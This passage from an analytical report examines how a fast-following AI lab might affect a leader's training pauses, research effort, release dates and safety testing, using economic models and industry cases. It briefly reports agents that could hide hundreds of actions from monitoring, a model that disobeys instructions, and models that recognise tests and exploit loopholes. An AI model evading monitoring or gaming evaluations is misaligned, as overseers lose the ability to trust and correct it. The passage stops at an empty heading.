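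Training and using a model that disobeys instructions could have led to another break-in or lost OpenAI business customers. Those risks are reasons to stop however close the nearest rival is, and they may be why the pauses happened at all. Fortune reported that OpenAI insisted its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and the company had already promised in its Preparedness Framework to protect Critical models during development. But it put the broader measures in place only after an accident had embarrassed it. A danger that gave no such warning would be a much harder test of a company's willingness to slow down, and a company with a rival close behind might carry on.

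### How long a pause can last

OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning total 25 days. A developer with a two-month lead could have made both and still been about five weeks ahead. The extra control work in Bostrom's example takes six months, and nobody has paused for close to that long. Competition might therefore affect how long a pause lasts more than whether it happens.

It is difficult to tell whether competition shortened these pauses. OpenAI had an engineering reason to restart when it did, since it had repaired the flaws it knew about and cut the connection to the internet, but it restarted on its own judgement. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI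 said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A developer with a six-month lead could have waited for outsiders to check before restarting, though it is unclear whether OpenAI would have done so.

OpenAI has since argued for making some of these checks routine. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September while its training was still paused, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a regulator required this of every lab, the time spent complying would not reduce any lab's lead.

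Anthropic has been more open about how a pause might hurt its business. In the filing for its stock-market listing, it disclosed that it had delayed the pre-training of a new model for more than a month because it wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of data, so delaying it delays every later stage. Anthropic also warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported. Companies list even unlikely risks in these filings, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic cut a pause short, and the company did delay the model despite the risk.

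Another report, so far sourced to only one Russian-language site, describes a six-week delay. According to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026), Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next flagship Claude model from November to January 2027 to improve its security and control systems. This may be the delay in the filing or an additional one. Anthropic reportedly transferred more than 100 specialists to security work and introduced a 14-day cooling-off period after training a model, during which staff may not use it to speed up further development. Amodei's main worry was that AI systems would build more powerful successors faster than people could monitor them.

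If the report is accurate, this is the strongest evidence so far that a developer in a close race will slow its research because of a future danger, and not only to clean up after an accident. InfoCity also reports that Amodei asked the US government to require pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of AI. Even 60 days is longer than any training pause whose length OpenAI or Anthropic has disclosed. This fits the reasoning behind version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, since a company that fears falling behind can accept a much longer pause if its rivals have to stop too.

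## How a close rival changes the leader's research effort

Since the late 1970s, economists have studied whether a close rival makes the leader do research faster than it would alone. They have mostly used models of patent races, in which firms spend money to be first with an invention and win the patent. In some of these models a close rival makes the leader put more effort into research, and in others less.

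### Working harder to get clear

In a 1987 model by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, two firms must each complete several steps to win a prize. A firm that spends more will probably complete its next step sooner, but luck also matters. When the firms are level, a single step can greatly change each one's chance of winning, so both spend heavily. A firm that is far ahead will probably win anyway, so another step adds little to its chances. The follower has even less reason to spend, because a step forward would still leave it behind.

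In Harris and Vickers's model, the leader outspends the follower because completing another step moves it towards an easy win, whereas a follower that catches up only gets an expensive contest on equal terms. Both firms therefore do more research as the gap narrows. Critics of fast followers usually have this mechanism in mind, but Harris and Vickers assumed that the follower was trying to win.

### Followers that give up

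A follower may instead drop out. Suppose an invention is worth 50 to whichever firm makes it first, and each month of work costs a firm 10. The leader needs three more months and the follower needs four. If both carry on, the leader wins and the follower has spent 30 for nothing. The leader has no reason to stop, since it spends 30 to gain 50. The follower knows this and quits at once, and the leader can then finish at whatever pace is cheapest. Firms in such a race have a strong reason to act early to preempt their rivals, because even a small early lead is enough to make a rival quit.

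The outcome changes if the follower can leapfrog, or overtake the leader without first drawing level. Say it could spend 10 on a different method with a 30 per cent chance of producing the invention within the month. The attempt is worth 15 on average, so the follower stays in and the leader can't relax. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists a 1983 paper by Drew Fudenberg and three colleagues among the early models of preemption, leapfrogging and discouraged followers. Fudenberg and Koh add a shared risk of disaster, which none of those early models includes.

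There is some evidence of discouragement in real patent races. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, identified races in patent records and compared winners with losers, using a method designed to isolate the effect of winning. IPWatchdog's summary of the research, *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020), reports that winners did 14 per cent more follow-up innovation and losers were almost three times as likely to abandon their invention. But a patent forces the loser to find a way around the winner's technology, whereas an AI company that finishes second can usually still sell its model.

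Firms in fields with frequent races also took out 53 per cent more patents. This appears to support the critics, though the figure may overstate how much more these firms invented, because they seemed to patent in smaller steps. Promising fields probably also attract both rivals and research, which could explain part of the difference.

### Competing away the profits

Another group of models starts from what firms earn when their technology is level. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) sets out a simple version with two firms, in which neither can get more than one technological step ahead. When one firm leads, it earns a profit π and the other earns nothing. When the firms are level, each earns (1 − Δ)π, where Δ measures how fiercely they compete. At Δ = 0.5 they avoid competing and each earns half of what a leader would, and at Δ = 1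 a price war leaves them with no profit.

A level firm that moves ahead therefore raises its profit by Δπ. This gain is twice as large in a price war as it is when the firms split the profit, so a price war gives them a stronger reason to do research. If z is a level firm's research effort, and effort costs z²/2, the firm does best to choose

z = √((ρ + h)² + 2Δπ) − (ρ + h)

where ρ is the firm's impatience and h is the rate at which a firm that has fallen behind catches up by copying, without doing any research. With π = 0.5, ρ = 0.1 and h = 0.4, effort rises from 0.37 when the firms split the profit to 0.62 in a price war. Economists call this the escape-competition effect.

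Competition can encourage research when firms are level, but fierce competition discourages an impatient firm that is behind, because catching up would only lead to a price war. A 2005 paper by Philippe Aghion and four co-authors combined these two effects to explain why innovation might follow an inverted U, rising and then falling as competition increases. Where competition is weak, firms are level much of the time, so more competition stimulates research. Where competition is already fierce, one firm is usually ahead, and more competition mainly discourages the one behind. The paper found such a pattern in British industries by comparing patents with profit margins. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, described this evidence as suggestive.

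These results concern competition between level firms more than the size of the gap between a leader and a follower. In the simple version of the model, a leader does no research while it is ahead, because the follower would automatically copy the leader's previous technology and stay one step behind. The leader resumes research only when the follower catches up. This assumption overstates how much a close follower would spur a leader that always has something to gain from getting further ahead.

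### When a rival copies quickly

Under the formula, easier copying can also reduce effort in a price war, which counts against the critics. If h rises from 0.4 to 0.9, effort falls from 0.62 to 0.41. A lead that lasts only a few weeks earns money for only that long, so it justifies less research.

Aghion and colleagues assumed that when two firms are level, both try to get ahead. If the rival instead catches up just as fast but never tries to overtake, the leader's effort in a price war falls from 0.62 to 0.54, using the numbers above.

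How quickly the follower catches up matters more. If it does so m times a year on average, the leader's best effort when level comes from the same formula with m in place of h. The leader takes 1/z years on average to get ahead, then waits 1/m years for the follower, so it makes one advance every 1/z + 1/m years. Aghion and colleagues didn't analyse this case, but it follows from their equations. With π = 0.5, ρ = 0.1 and a price war whenever the firms are level, the results are as follows:

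| Average time the follower takes to match | Leader's effort when level | Advances per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 2 years | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 6 months | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 3 months | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 month | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The pattern in these figures is informative, but their sizes don't apply to AI because the profit and cost units are arbitrary. The leader does no research for years if its follower is slow, and very little if the follower is so fast that the leader has hardly any time to profit from an advance. The first result depends on the doubtful assumption that leaders stop doing research while they are ahead, but the second requires only that they do research for the profits a lead brings.

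Goettler and Gordon dropped the assumption that leaders stop doing research, and simulated two equally capable chip makers under different degrees of copying. When copying was as easy as they estimated it to be in the real chip industry, the leader did less research as its rival got closer. The two firms took turns leading, so losing the lead once did little lasting harm, and a firm well ahead was worth about $75 billion more than the one behind. Without copying, the difference was more than $300 billion, and the leader did more research as its rival got closer, with the most when the rival was one step behind. A firm that fell seven steps behind gave up, and the leader then did less research too.

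| Model | Effect of a smaller gap | Assumption that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Harris and Vickers, 1987 | Both firms do more research | Both want the prize, and either could still win |
| Fudenberg and three colleagues, 1983 | None if the follower has already quit; more research if it can leapfrog | Each firm sees the other's progress |
| Aghion and colleagues | The leader resumes research once the firms are level | A leader can't get more than one step ahead |
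| Goettler and Gordon, easy copying | The leader does less research | A firm that falls behind can soon lead again |
| Goettler and Gordon, no copying | The leader does more research | A firm that falls behind may never recover |

### Research races in the laboratory

Aghion and colleagues tested their model on 86 people in Zurich, most of them students. Players competed in pairs and paid for a chance of moving up one technological step. A 20 per cent chance cost 24 points and a 40 per cent chance cost 96. The player in front earned 200 points a round and the player behind earned nothing. When players were level, each earned 100 points in the version without competition and nothing in the version with full competition. To represent copying, players who were behind had their chance of moving up raised by 30 percentage points for free.

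The researchers assigned starting positions at random and analysed only first-round choices. This avoids the problem in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, where players could get ahead only by cutting corners.

Full competition made tied players try harder. They raised their chosen chance of success by about 10 percentage points (35 per cent) in the longer game, which had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, and by about 6 points (28 per cent) in the shorter game, which had an 80 per cent chance. It also made players who were behind cut their chosen chance of success, by about 6 points in the longer game and 11 points in the shorter one.

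In a second experiment, 118 people played for 50 rounds. Average research increased with competition. The leading player in each pair finished, on average, on step 11.7 without competition, 12.2 with moderate competition and 13.5 with full competition.

These experiments are good evidence that people work harder to escape a tie when being tied pays badly. They are weaker evidence about a leader with a follower close behind. In the first experiment, a player who was ahead couldn't invest at all. Both experiments also varied how much tied players earned, whereas a fast follower mainly changes how much of the time the leader is tied with a rival. And any player who caught up could then overtake the leader.

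Experiments on patent races come closer to testing the effect of the gap, but their results conflict. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers' model and found only limited support for it. Investment mostly did not vary with the gap as the model predicts, and leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. Players who were level invested more near the end of the race, but players in general tended to invest more as they progressed.

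Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found results closer to the theory. They paired players at random and gave some of them a head start. Players who were level put in the most effort, followed by leaders and then followers. Play moved closer to the theoretical prediction in the second half of each session. Players also invested more after a round in which knowledge spilled over from one to the other. This seems to count against the argument that copying discourages research, although receiving knowledge may encourage a player even if the prospect of losing it does not.

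### Intel without AMD

Goettler and Gordon's study of Intel and AMD is the most relevant evidence from a real industry, because it estimates how fast a leading technology company would have innovated if its main rival had never existed. Intel and the smaller AMD made about 95 per cent of the central processors in personal computers. Goettler and Gordon used quarterly data from 1993 to 2004 on prices, sales, costs, research spending and processor speed to estimate what buyers valued and how productive each company's research was. They then simulated the industry with and without AMD.

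With AMD present, the best available processor improved by a step of 20 per cent in 59.9 per cent of quarters. Without AMD, it did so in 62.4 per cent of quarters, making innovation 4.2 per cent faster, or about one extra step every ten years. When Goettler and Gordon replaced AMD with an exact copy of Intel, the share of quarters with a step fell to 50.1 per cent, because the price war between equals left little profit to reward research.

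Without AMD, Intel would have kept innovating because processors don't wear out. In 2004, 82 per cent of people buying a PC already had one, so Intel had to make its new chips much better than its old ones to persuade them to upgrade. Without a rival, it could also have charged more for each upgrade, an average of about $297 compared with $194 across the industry. The higher prices would have left buyers about $12 billion a year worse off, even after counting the better chips.

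In the simulation without AMD, Intel spent about $1.67 billion a quarter on research, twice what the two companies spent together in the simulation with AMD. The rate of progress changed much less, so a rival can have a large effect on a leader's research budget but only a small one on how fast it advances.

Nobody has observed Intel without AMD, so the 4.2 per cent depends on the model being right. The model fails a formal test against the data, as models of this kind often do, and its conclusion reverses if companies ignore the effect of today's prices on future sales. The result also depends on how easily firms can copy each other. In the simulations with two equal firms, cutting the estimated ease of copying by 60 per cent made them innovate 11.2 per cent faster than a monopolist. The study is a good reason to doubt that a rival always speeds up a leader, but it doesn't show that removing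 a rival would speed up an AI company.

### From chips to AI models

Leapfrogging is common in AI, and Anthropic has gone from following OpenAI to often leading it. A company that has fallen behind therefore has good reason to keep competing. But if a company can expect to regain the lead soon, it has less to lose from falling behind once, which is why the leader in Goettler and Gordon's simulations put less effort into research as its rival caught up.

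AI companies also replace their models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a follower that took four months to match a model would hardly reduce its sales, because the leader would already have replaced it. A follower that took three weeks would leave the leader's model unmatched for only about a quarter of its life.

Customers can probably switch between AI models more easily than they could switch between chips. Goettler and Gordon estimated that buyers would pay $194 more for an Intel processor than for an equally good one from AMD, and AMD never got more than 22 per cent of sales, even when its chips were faster. Many customers rent AI models by the month or pay for what they use, although companies that have built software around one model may find switching costly. In the chip simulations, two rivals did more research as their products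 became closer substitutes, up to the point where the weaker firm gave up.

Renting also weakens the main reason Intel would have innovated without a rival, which was the need to persuade owners to replace their chips. An AI company can keep earning from an existing model. It also has many first-time customers to win, and Goettler and Gordon found that enough new buyers would make two competing chip makers innovate faster than a monopolist. But they found that when products lose their value faster, competing firms reduce their innovation more than a monopolist does, because buyers gain less from a better product they will use only briefly. It is unclear whether this applies to customers who can choose a new model every month.

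AMD wasn't strictly a fast follower, because it tried to beat Intel and its processors were ahead in about a sixth of the quarters studied. The study is therefore better evidence about a rival that sometimes leads than about one that has chosen not to. The two companies also licensed much of their technology to each other, which made catching up easier.

AI differs from chips mainly in how a better product affects the next round of research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a period in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He assumes that research becomes ten times as productive over this period for the same computing power. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and half of the capability gain comes in the last three. A company three months ahead near the end would therefore lead by about half of the total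 gain. These figures are scenario assumptions, not measurements, but they show how a small lead in time could become a very large lead in capability.

### Followers that only match

A fast follower weakens the leader's commercial reason for research if it matches new models within weeks and competes on price. It strengthens that reason if the leader can escape the price war for long enough to profit. Since AI companies replace models every few months, a follower two or three weeks behind probably discourages the leader's research, while one several months behind may encourage it. If the leader doesn't trust the follower to stop once it catches up, Harris and Vickers' argument applies in full.

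A fast follower discourages the leader less if the leader mainly wants a better model for its own research, because copying what customers can buy does not take away that benefit. Gan finds that the contest between labs disappears if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, but a fast follower matches only released models, and only after a delay.

A leader that worries about imitation can also hide its progress. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that make a useful breakthrough on the way to a final invention and can either disclose it or keep it secret. Very large rewards for winning can lead them to keep it secret, which slows innovation overall because others can't build on it. If an AI company keeps its best model secret, a follower that matches every released model may still be too far behind to affect how hard the leader works.

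## How a matching release changes rivals' release dates and safety testing

A leading lab with a finished model can respond to a rival's release by moving up its own release date, but it may then have to choose between releasing quickly and testing fully.

### Deploying now or testing first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, modelled two equally placed firms, each with a finished AI system that may or may not be safe. In the first of two periods, each firm either deploys its system or tests it in private. A firm that tests its system first can deploy it in the second period.

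A firm that has the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe system. An unsafe system causes an accident as soon as the firm deploys it, and the firm then pays a liability, L, and withdraws the system. Firms that deploy together split the market, so each gets half the profit or pays half the liability. A firm that deploys a safe system before its rival keeps more than half the market after the rival arrives. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage partly to data from early users and partly to the cost of switching systems.

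Suppose that a system has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, that an accident would cost a firm 10, and that testing catches every unsafe system. Suppose also that the firms' systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. A firm that deploys alone in the first period then loses 0.1 on average in that period (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10). If both firms test first, each can expect 0.45, half of the second-period profit from a system that is safe 90 per cent of the time. If both deploy in the first period, they also share that period's loss, so each can expect only 0.40.

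Both firms would therefore be better off if both tested. Whether they do depends on how much of the market the first firm keeps. The following figures come from applying Choi and colleagues' formulas to this example, with both periods counting equally:

| Share the first firm keeps | If the rival tests: value of deploying now (testing is worth 0.45) | If the rival deploys: value of testing (deploying is worth 0.40) | Outcome |
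|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.27 | Both deploy untested systems |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.36 | Both deploy, or both test |
| 55% | 0.395 | 0.405 | Both test |

At 70 per cent, each firm gains by deploying immediately, whatever the other does. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Such a race is more likely when the firms use similar technology, because if one firm's system is safe, the other's probably is too, and each firm can then expect a competitor in the second period.

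At 60 per cent, neither firm wants to deploy first, but neither wants to still be testing while the other sells. Choi and colleagues describe this kind of rush as driven by "fear of missing out". If each firm trusts the other to test, neither gains by deploying early, so a believable public promise to test might be enough to prevent the rush. Preventing it is harder at 70 per cent, because a firm would profit from breaking its promise.

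In this example, fear of missing out depends entirely on the assumption that a firm's liability halves when its rival takes half the market. That seems reasonable for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but less reasonable for a system that helps one terrorist build a weapon. If a rival's release halved a firm's sales but left its liability unchanged, deploying early would become less attractive.

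A rival also changes a firm's decision only when the cost of an accident falls within a certain range. If an accident cost less than 9, a firm without a rival would deploy an untested system, because doing so would be profitable in the first period alone. If the first firm keeps 70 per cent of the market and an accident costs more than 12.6, neither firm would deploy early even if the other did. A company that expects to pay for little of the harm it causes may therefore rush even without a follower.

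### A rival that never goes first

The two firms in the model are equally ready to go first, whereas a fast follower waits for the leader. If the leader in the 70 per cent case knew that its rival would wait, it could test its system and still have the market to itself in the second period, which is worth 0.9. Deploying immediately would be worth only 0.53, because the follower would match the system and take 30 per cent of the market. Choi and colleagues didn't analyse such a follower, but under their assumptions its presence gives the leader no reason to hurry its first release. The comparison favours testing first, though, because the model ends before the follower can match the tested system.

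A fast follower might even discourage haste by making it less valuable to be first. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, partly because cheap alternatives reduce the first mover's advantage. In the example, when the share that the first firm keeps falls from 70 to 55 per cent, both firms test their systems instead of neither. A follower that quickly matched new models could have the same effect, provided customers were willing to switch.

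Critics of fast-following worry mainly about the leader's next release. Once a follower has matched the leader's current system, the leader may lose sales until it releases a better one, so it has a reason to release that one sooner. Each firm in the model has only one system, so it can't be used to estimate how strong that reason is.

### Waiting to learn from a rival's release

Choi and colleagues also describe a firm that behaves much like a cautious follower. Suppose the first firm keeps 55 per cent of the market, as in the last row of the table, but testing catches only half of unsafe systems. If both firms test, each can now expect only 0.075, because both might deploy an unsafe system that passed its tests. Deploying alone in the first period is worth 0.395, so one firm does better by going first.

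The other firm then does best to wait. If its rival's system causes an accident, it learns that its own is unsafe too and never deploys it. If there is no accident, it enters the market with a system it knows is safe. Waiting is worth 0.405 to it, slightly more than the 0.40 it would get by deploying alongside its rival. But if the first firm kept 70 per cent, waiting would be worth only 0.27, and both would deploy. Under some conditions, each firm waits for the other to deploy first, even though they would earn more in total by deploying.

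The waiting firm is careful with its own system, but it learns what can go wrong from a rival's release that exposes the public to risk. Its waiting doesn't make that release any safer. Choi and colleagues find that if an accident would do enough damage to society, and the two periods matter equally, it would be best for neither firm to deploy in the first period.

A follower that waits two months also learns only about dangers that appear in that time, so it would miss a flaw that criminals discover a year after the leader's release. The firms in the model can withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe, but a company that has published its system's weights can't recall the copies.

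The model is better suited to explaining release dates than testing quality. Its firms either test for a whole period or deploy without testing first, and Choi and colleagues leave out investment in safety. Real companies can shorten a test, use fewer staff or ignore a worrying result.

### What haste does to scientific work

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, offer an unusual chance to measure how competition affects quality. They upload these structures to the Protein Data Bank, a public database that scores each one on objective measures, such as the amount of detail in the experimental data. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) analysed 20,434 structures, each the first in the database for its group of near-identical proteins.

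Researchers used what was already known about each protein to predict how often others would cite work on its structure. They compared promising structures, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. Races between two teams to publish a structure were uncommon, but about 60 per cent more likely for promising structures (about 10 per cent of structures, compared with 6 per cent). Scientists finished promising structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

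The difficulty of studying important proteins does not seem to fully explain the difference in quality. Hill and Stein found that accounting for a protein's size and complexity reduced the difference by only about 10 per cent. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to fill gaps in the database. These groups publish journal articles on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less to gain from being first. The difference in quality between promising proteins and others was much smaller in their work than in other scientists' work. If difficulty were the whole explanation, it should have been about the same.

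From this comparison, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortened work on promising structures by more than four months, or about 20 per cent, and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The lower quality could matter for drug design, because about 35 per cent of structures from ordinary labs were not detailed enough for that use by one published standard.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a hypothetical project was. Scientists who read that the project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This supports a causal explanation, though it measures what scientists said they would do rather than what they did.

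The evidence on speed is weaker than the evidence on quality. The database records only the later stages of a project, and the difference in time is not statistically significant when comparing projects by the same lead scientist. Teams that turned out to be in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were not measurably worse. Hill and Stein argue that the races they could identify are a poor measure of the competition scientists feared, because teams usually don't know who else is working on the same protein.

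*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier study of such races in this field, found that the winners got more attention but that the losing teams were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish. People may therefore rush even when second place is worth having, as it is in the AI market.

However, the biologists feared that someone else would publish first, so the study is better evidence about a rival that might overtake the leader than about one that only matches it.

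Later teams often improved the rushed structures and eventually recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. AI companies can also improve a model after releasing it, but they can't undo harm it has already done.

### DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini

The clearest public statement that a matching release changed a leader's plans came from OpenAI's Sam Altman on 28 January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that reasoned step by step about as well as OpenAI's o1 but cost much less to use. Altman called R1 impressive, wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and added, "we will pull up some releases" (Business Standard, *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*, 2025).

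Three days later OpenAI released o3-mini. investingLive's *OpenAI to launch new o3 model for free today* (2025) cites a Wired report that the release was "ahead of its originally planned schedule" and that the model would be free for everyone. Together with Altman's post, this looks like a leader rushing out a model because a follower had caught up.

But OpenAI had announced its schedule before DeepSeek released R1. In December 2024 it said o3-mini could be ready by the end of January, once outside researchers had tested it. On 17 January, Altman thanked those researchers and said OpenAI had finalised a version and would release it in "~a couple of weeks", according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* OpenAI released the model two weeks later, on 31 January.

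OpenAI released o3-mini when it had said it would, and the model's outside safety testing had apparently finished before R1 came out. Wired's sources may still have known of a later internal date, and DeepSeek may have sped up the final preparations by a few days. Altman also wrote of "some releases", so OpenAI may have brought other products forward. The episode is good evidence that a matching release can make a leading lab want to move faster, but weak evidence that R1 changed o3-mini's release date, and no evidence that OpenAI cut testing.

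DeepSeek's release affected how Altman saw OpenAI's position. Pastor reports in *Sam Altman says he was wrong about open source* that Altman admitted in a Reddit question-and-answer session soon afterwards that OpenAI had lost some of its lead. He also said the company might have been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed.

### Google and Moonshot

A company has more reason to hurry when a rival overtakes it than when a rival matches it, because its customers can then get something better elsewhere. ChatGPT put Google's parent company, Alphabet, behind in 2022. Alphabet declared a "code red", according to Semafor's *OpenAI faces stiffer competition as Google catches up* (2025). The episode shows how seriously a large company can take a rival's release, but OpenAI was leading the chatbot market at the time rather than following.

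By December 2025 Google's and OpenAI's positions had changed. Semafor reported that Google's latest models were as powerful as OpenAI's and that OpenAI was under growing pressure. Google could also offer its models through seven products with two billion users each, so some of that pressure came from Google's reach rather than the quality of its models. A follower with equally good models but a smaller audience would probably worry a leader less.

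In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reports that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). In a broader ranking it came close to those two models and finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, while costing 40 per cent less than Opus.

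Axios quoted an analyst who predicted that Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 would "trigger some code red for some", but it didn't identify any company that had moved a release date or shortened its testing. OpenAI and Anthropic were already building their next models, so a new release soon afterwards wouldn't show that Moonshot had caused it. Both companies also paused some of their training that summer because of their own security incidents, which suggests that competition from Kimi K3 didn't prevent them from accepting delays.

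Moonshot may also have given American companies a reason to delay releases. Anthropic accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of collecting millions of exchanges with American models and using them as training data. If this is true, releasing a model earlier lets a follower start copying it earlier.

### From months of testing to days

The strongest evidence of shortened testing concerns OpenAI in April 2025, but no particular rival's release explains it. The Financial Times reported on 11 April that the company had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess the risks of its models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously allowed months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

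According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report drew on eight people familiar with the matter and said that testing had become less thorough, with fewer resources as well as less time. Faster testing is not necessarily worse, since a company might automate some checks or reuse work from an earlier model, but the drop in thoroughness and resources suggests that OpenAI had reduced its safety effort.

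Whether competition caused OpenAI to shorten its tests is less certain. City AM and Investing.com both linked the change to OpenAI's efforts to stay ahead of its rivals, which is plausible because those rivals had come much closer since GPT-4. But a company might also shorten tests because it wants revenue sooner, releases models more often or has come to think that long tests find little. Separating these explanations would require internal records of why OpenAI set particular deadlines.

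City AM named Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as the rivals OpenAI was racing to stay ahead of. None of them had promised only to match the leader. Even if competition did cause the cuts, the reports don't show how much pressure a developer that made that promise would have added.

### When tests become less reliable

Choi and colleagues, drawing on the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, write that competition can lead companies to spend less time and money on managing risks. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that AI models now more often recognise when they are being tested and more often exploit loopholes in the tests. This makes cuts to risk management more worrying, because a company might miss a dangerous capability before release. Most risk management is also still voluntary, so companies in many places can decide how long to test.

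Testing still affects what companies do in a competitive market. Bengio and colleagues report that when tests in 2025 could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, several companies responded by adding safeguards, but still released the models.

Unreliable tests could also change who releases first. In the example where the first firm keeps 55 per cent of the market, less reliable testing leads one firm to deploy immediately while the other waits. Similarly, a leader that no longer trusts its tests may decide it will learn more by releasing a model than by testing it for another month, and a careful follower would benefit from what the leader learned.

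## What happens once the follower has drawn level

A follower that has matched the leader can stop there or try to overtake. A leader that slowed down has given up its lead in either case, but if the follower tries to overtake, the frontier also keeps moving despite the slowdown.

Fudenberg and Koh's model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* lets us work out how much this difference matters. They asked when two profit-seeking AI companies would slow down without a government forcing them to, and the answer depends heavily on what each company expects the other to do once they are level.

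### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the model, each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant rate g, which is less than 1, so a firm at full speed always advances faster than the threshold.

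There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster could happen at any moment, and the risk grows or stays the same as the firm moves further above. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the existing technology remains unsafe until the threshold rises to its level.

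In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at a rate of e^(αA − βB), where α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms do research at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, and the leader chooses its best response, which may mean slowing down or pausing until the follower catches up. Once the firms are level on the threshold, both keep to speed g. If they are level above it, they pause until safety catches up, unless safety is so far behind that waiting isn't worthwhile.

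A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by changing its own plan. Whether a pattern qualifies depends on the effective hazard, the constant risk of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk.

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; firms level on the threshold can't sustain pacing |
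| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing joint racing with joint pacing. If both firms race, each firm's capability grows faster by 1 − g, which adds (1 − g)(α − β) to its profit growth. When the risk is below that amount, both firms prefer joint racing to joint pacing.

The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. If the firm paces, it gives up (1 − g)α of growth and its rival doesn't slow down in return, so the risk must be higher for even a brief slowdown to be worthwhile. Between the cutoffs, each firm would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

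Pacing is more likely when safety research moves faster, the danger is greater and firms are more patient. But firms count only their own lost profits, so they may race at levels of risk that the public would not accept.

### The leader's choice

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and the threshold rises at half of full speed, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle region. The leader starts on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower starts at 0.10. If the leader keeps to the threshold and the follower goes at full speed, they draw level after 0.2 units of time, at a capability of 0.30.

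If the follower continues at full speed after drawing level, the leader has to race too. By slowing down, the leader has gained a short period of safety but lost its lead. It would do better to race from the start, which is worth 0.3448 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3396 for slowing down.

If the follower instead paces once it is level, both firms stay on the threshold permanently. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, slowing down is then worth about 0.3699 to the leader, 7 per cent more than racing. The follower behaves identically in the two cases until it draws level, so the leader's best choice depends entirely on what the follower does after that.

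### A follower that never goes first

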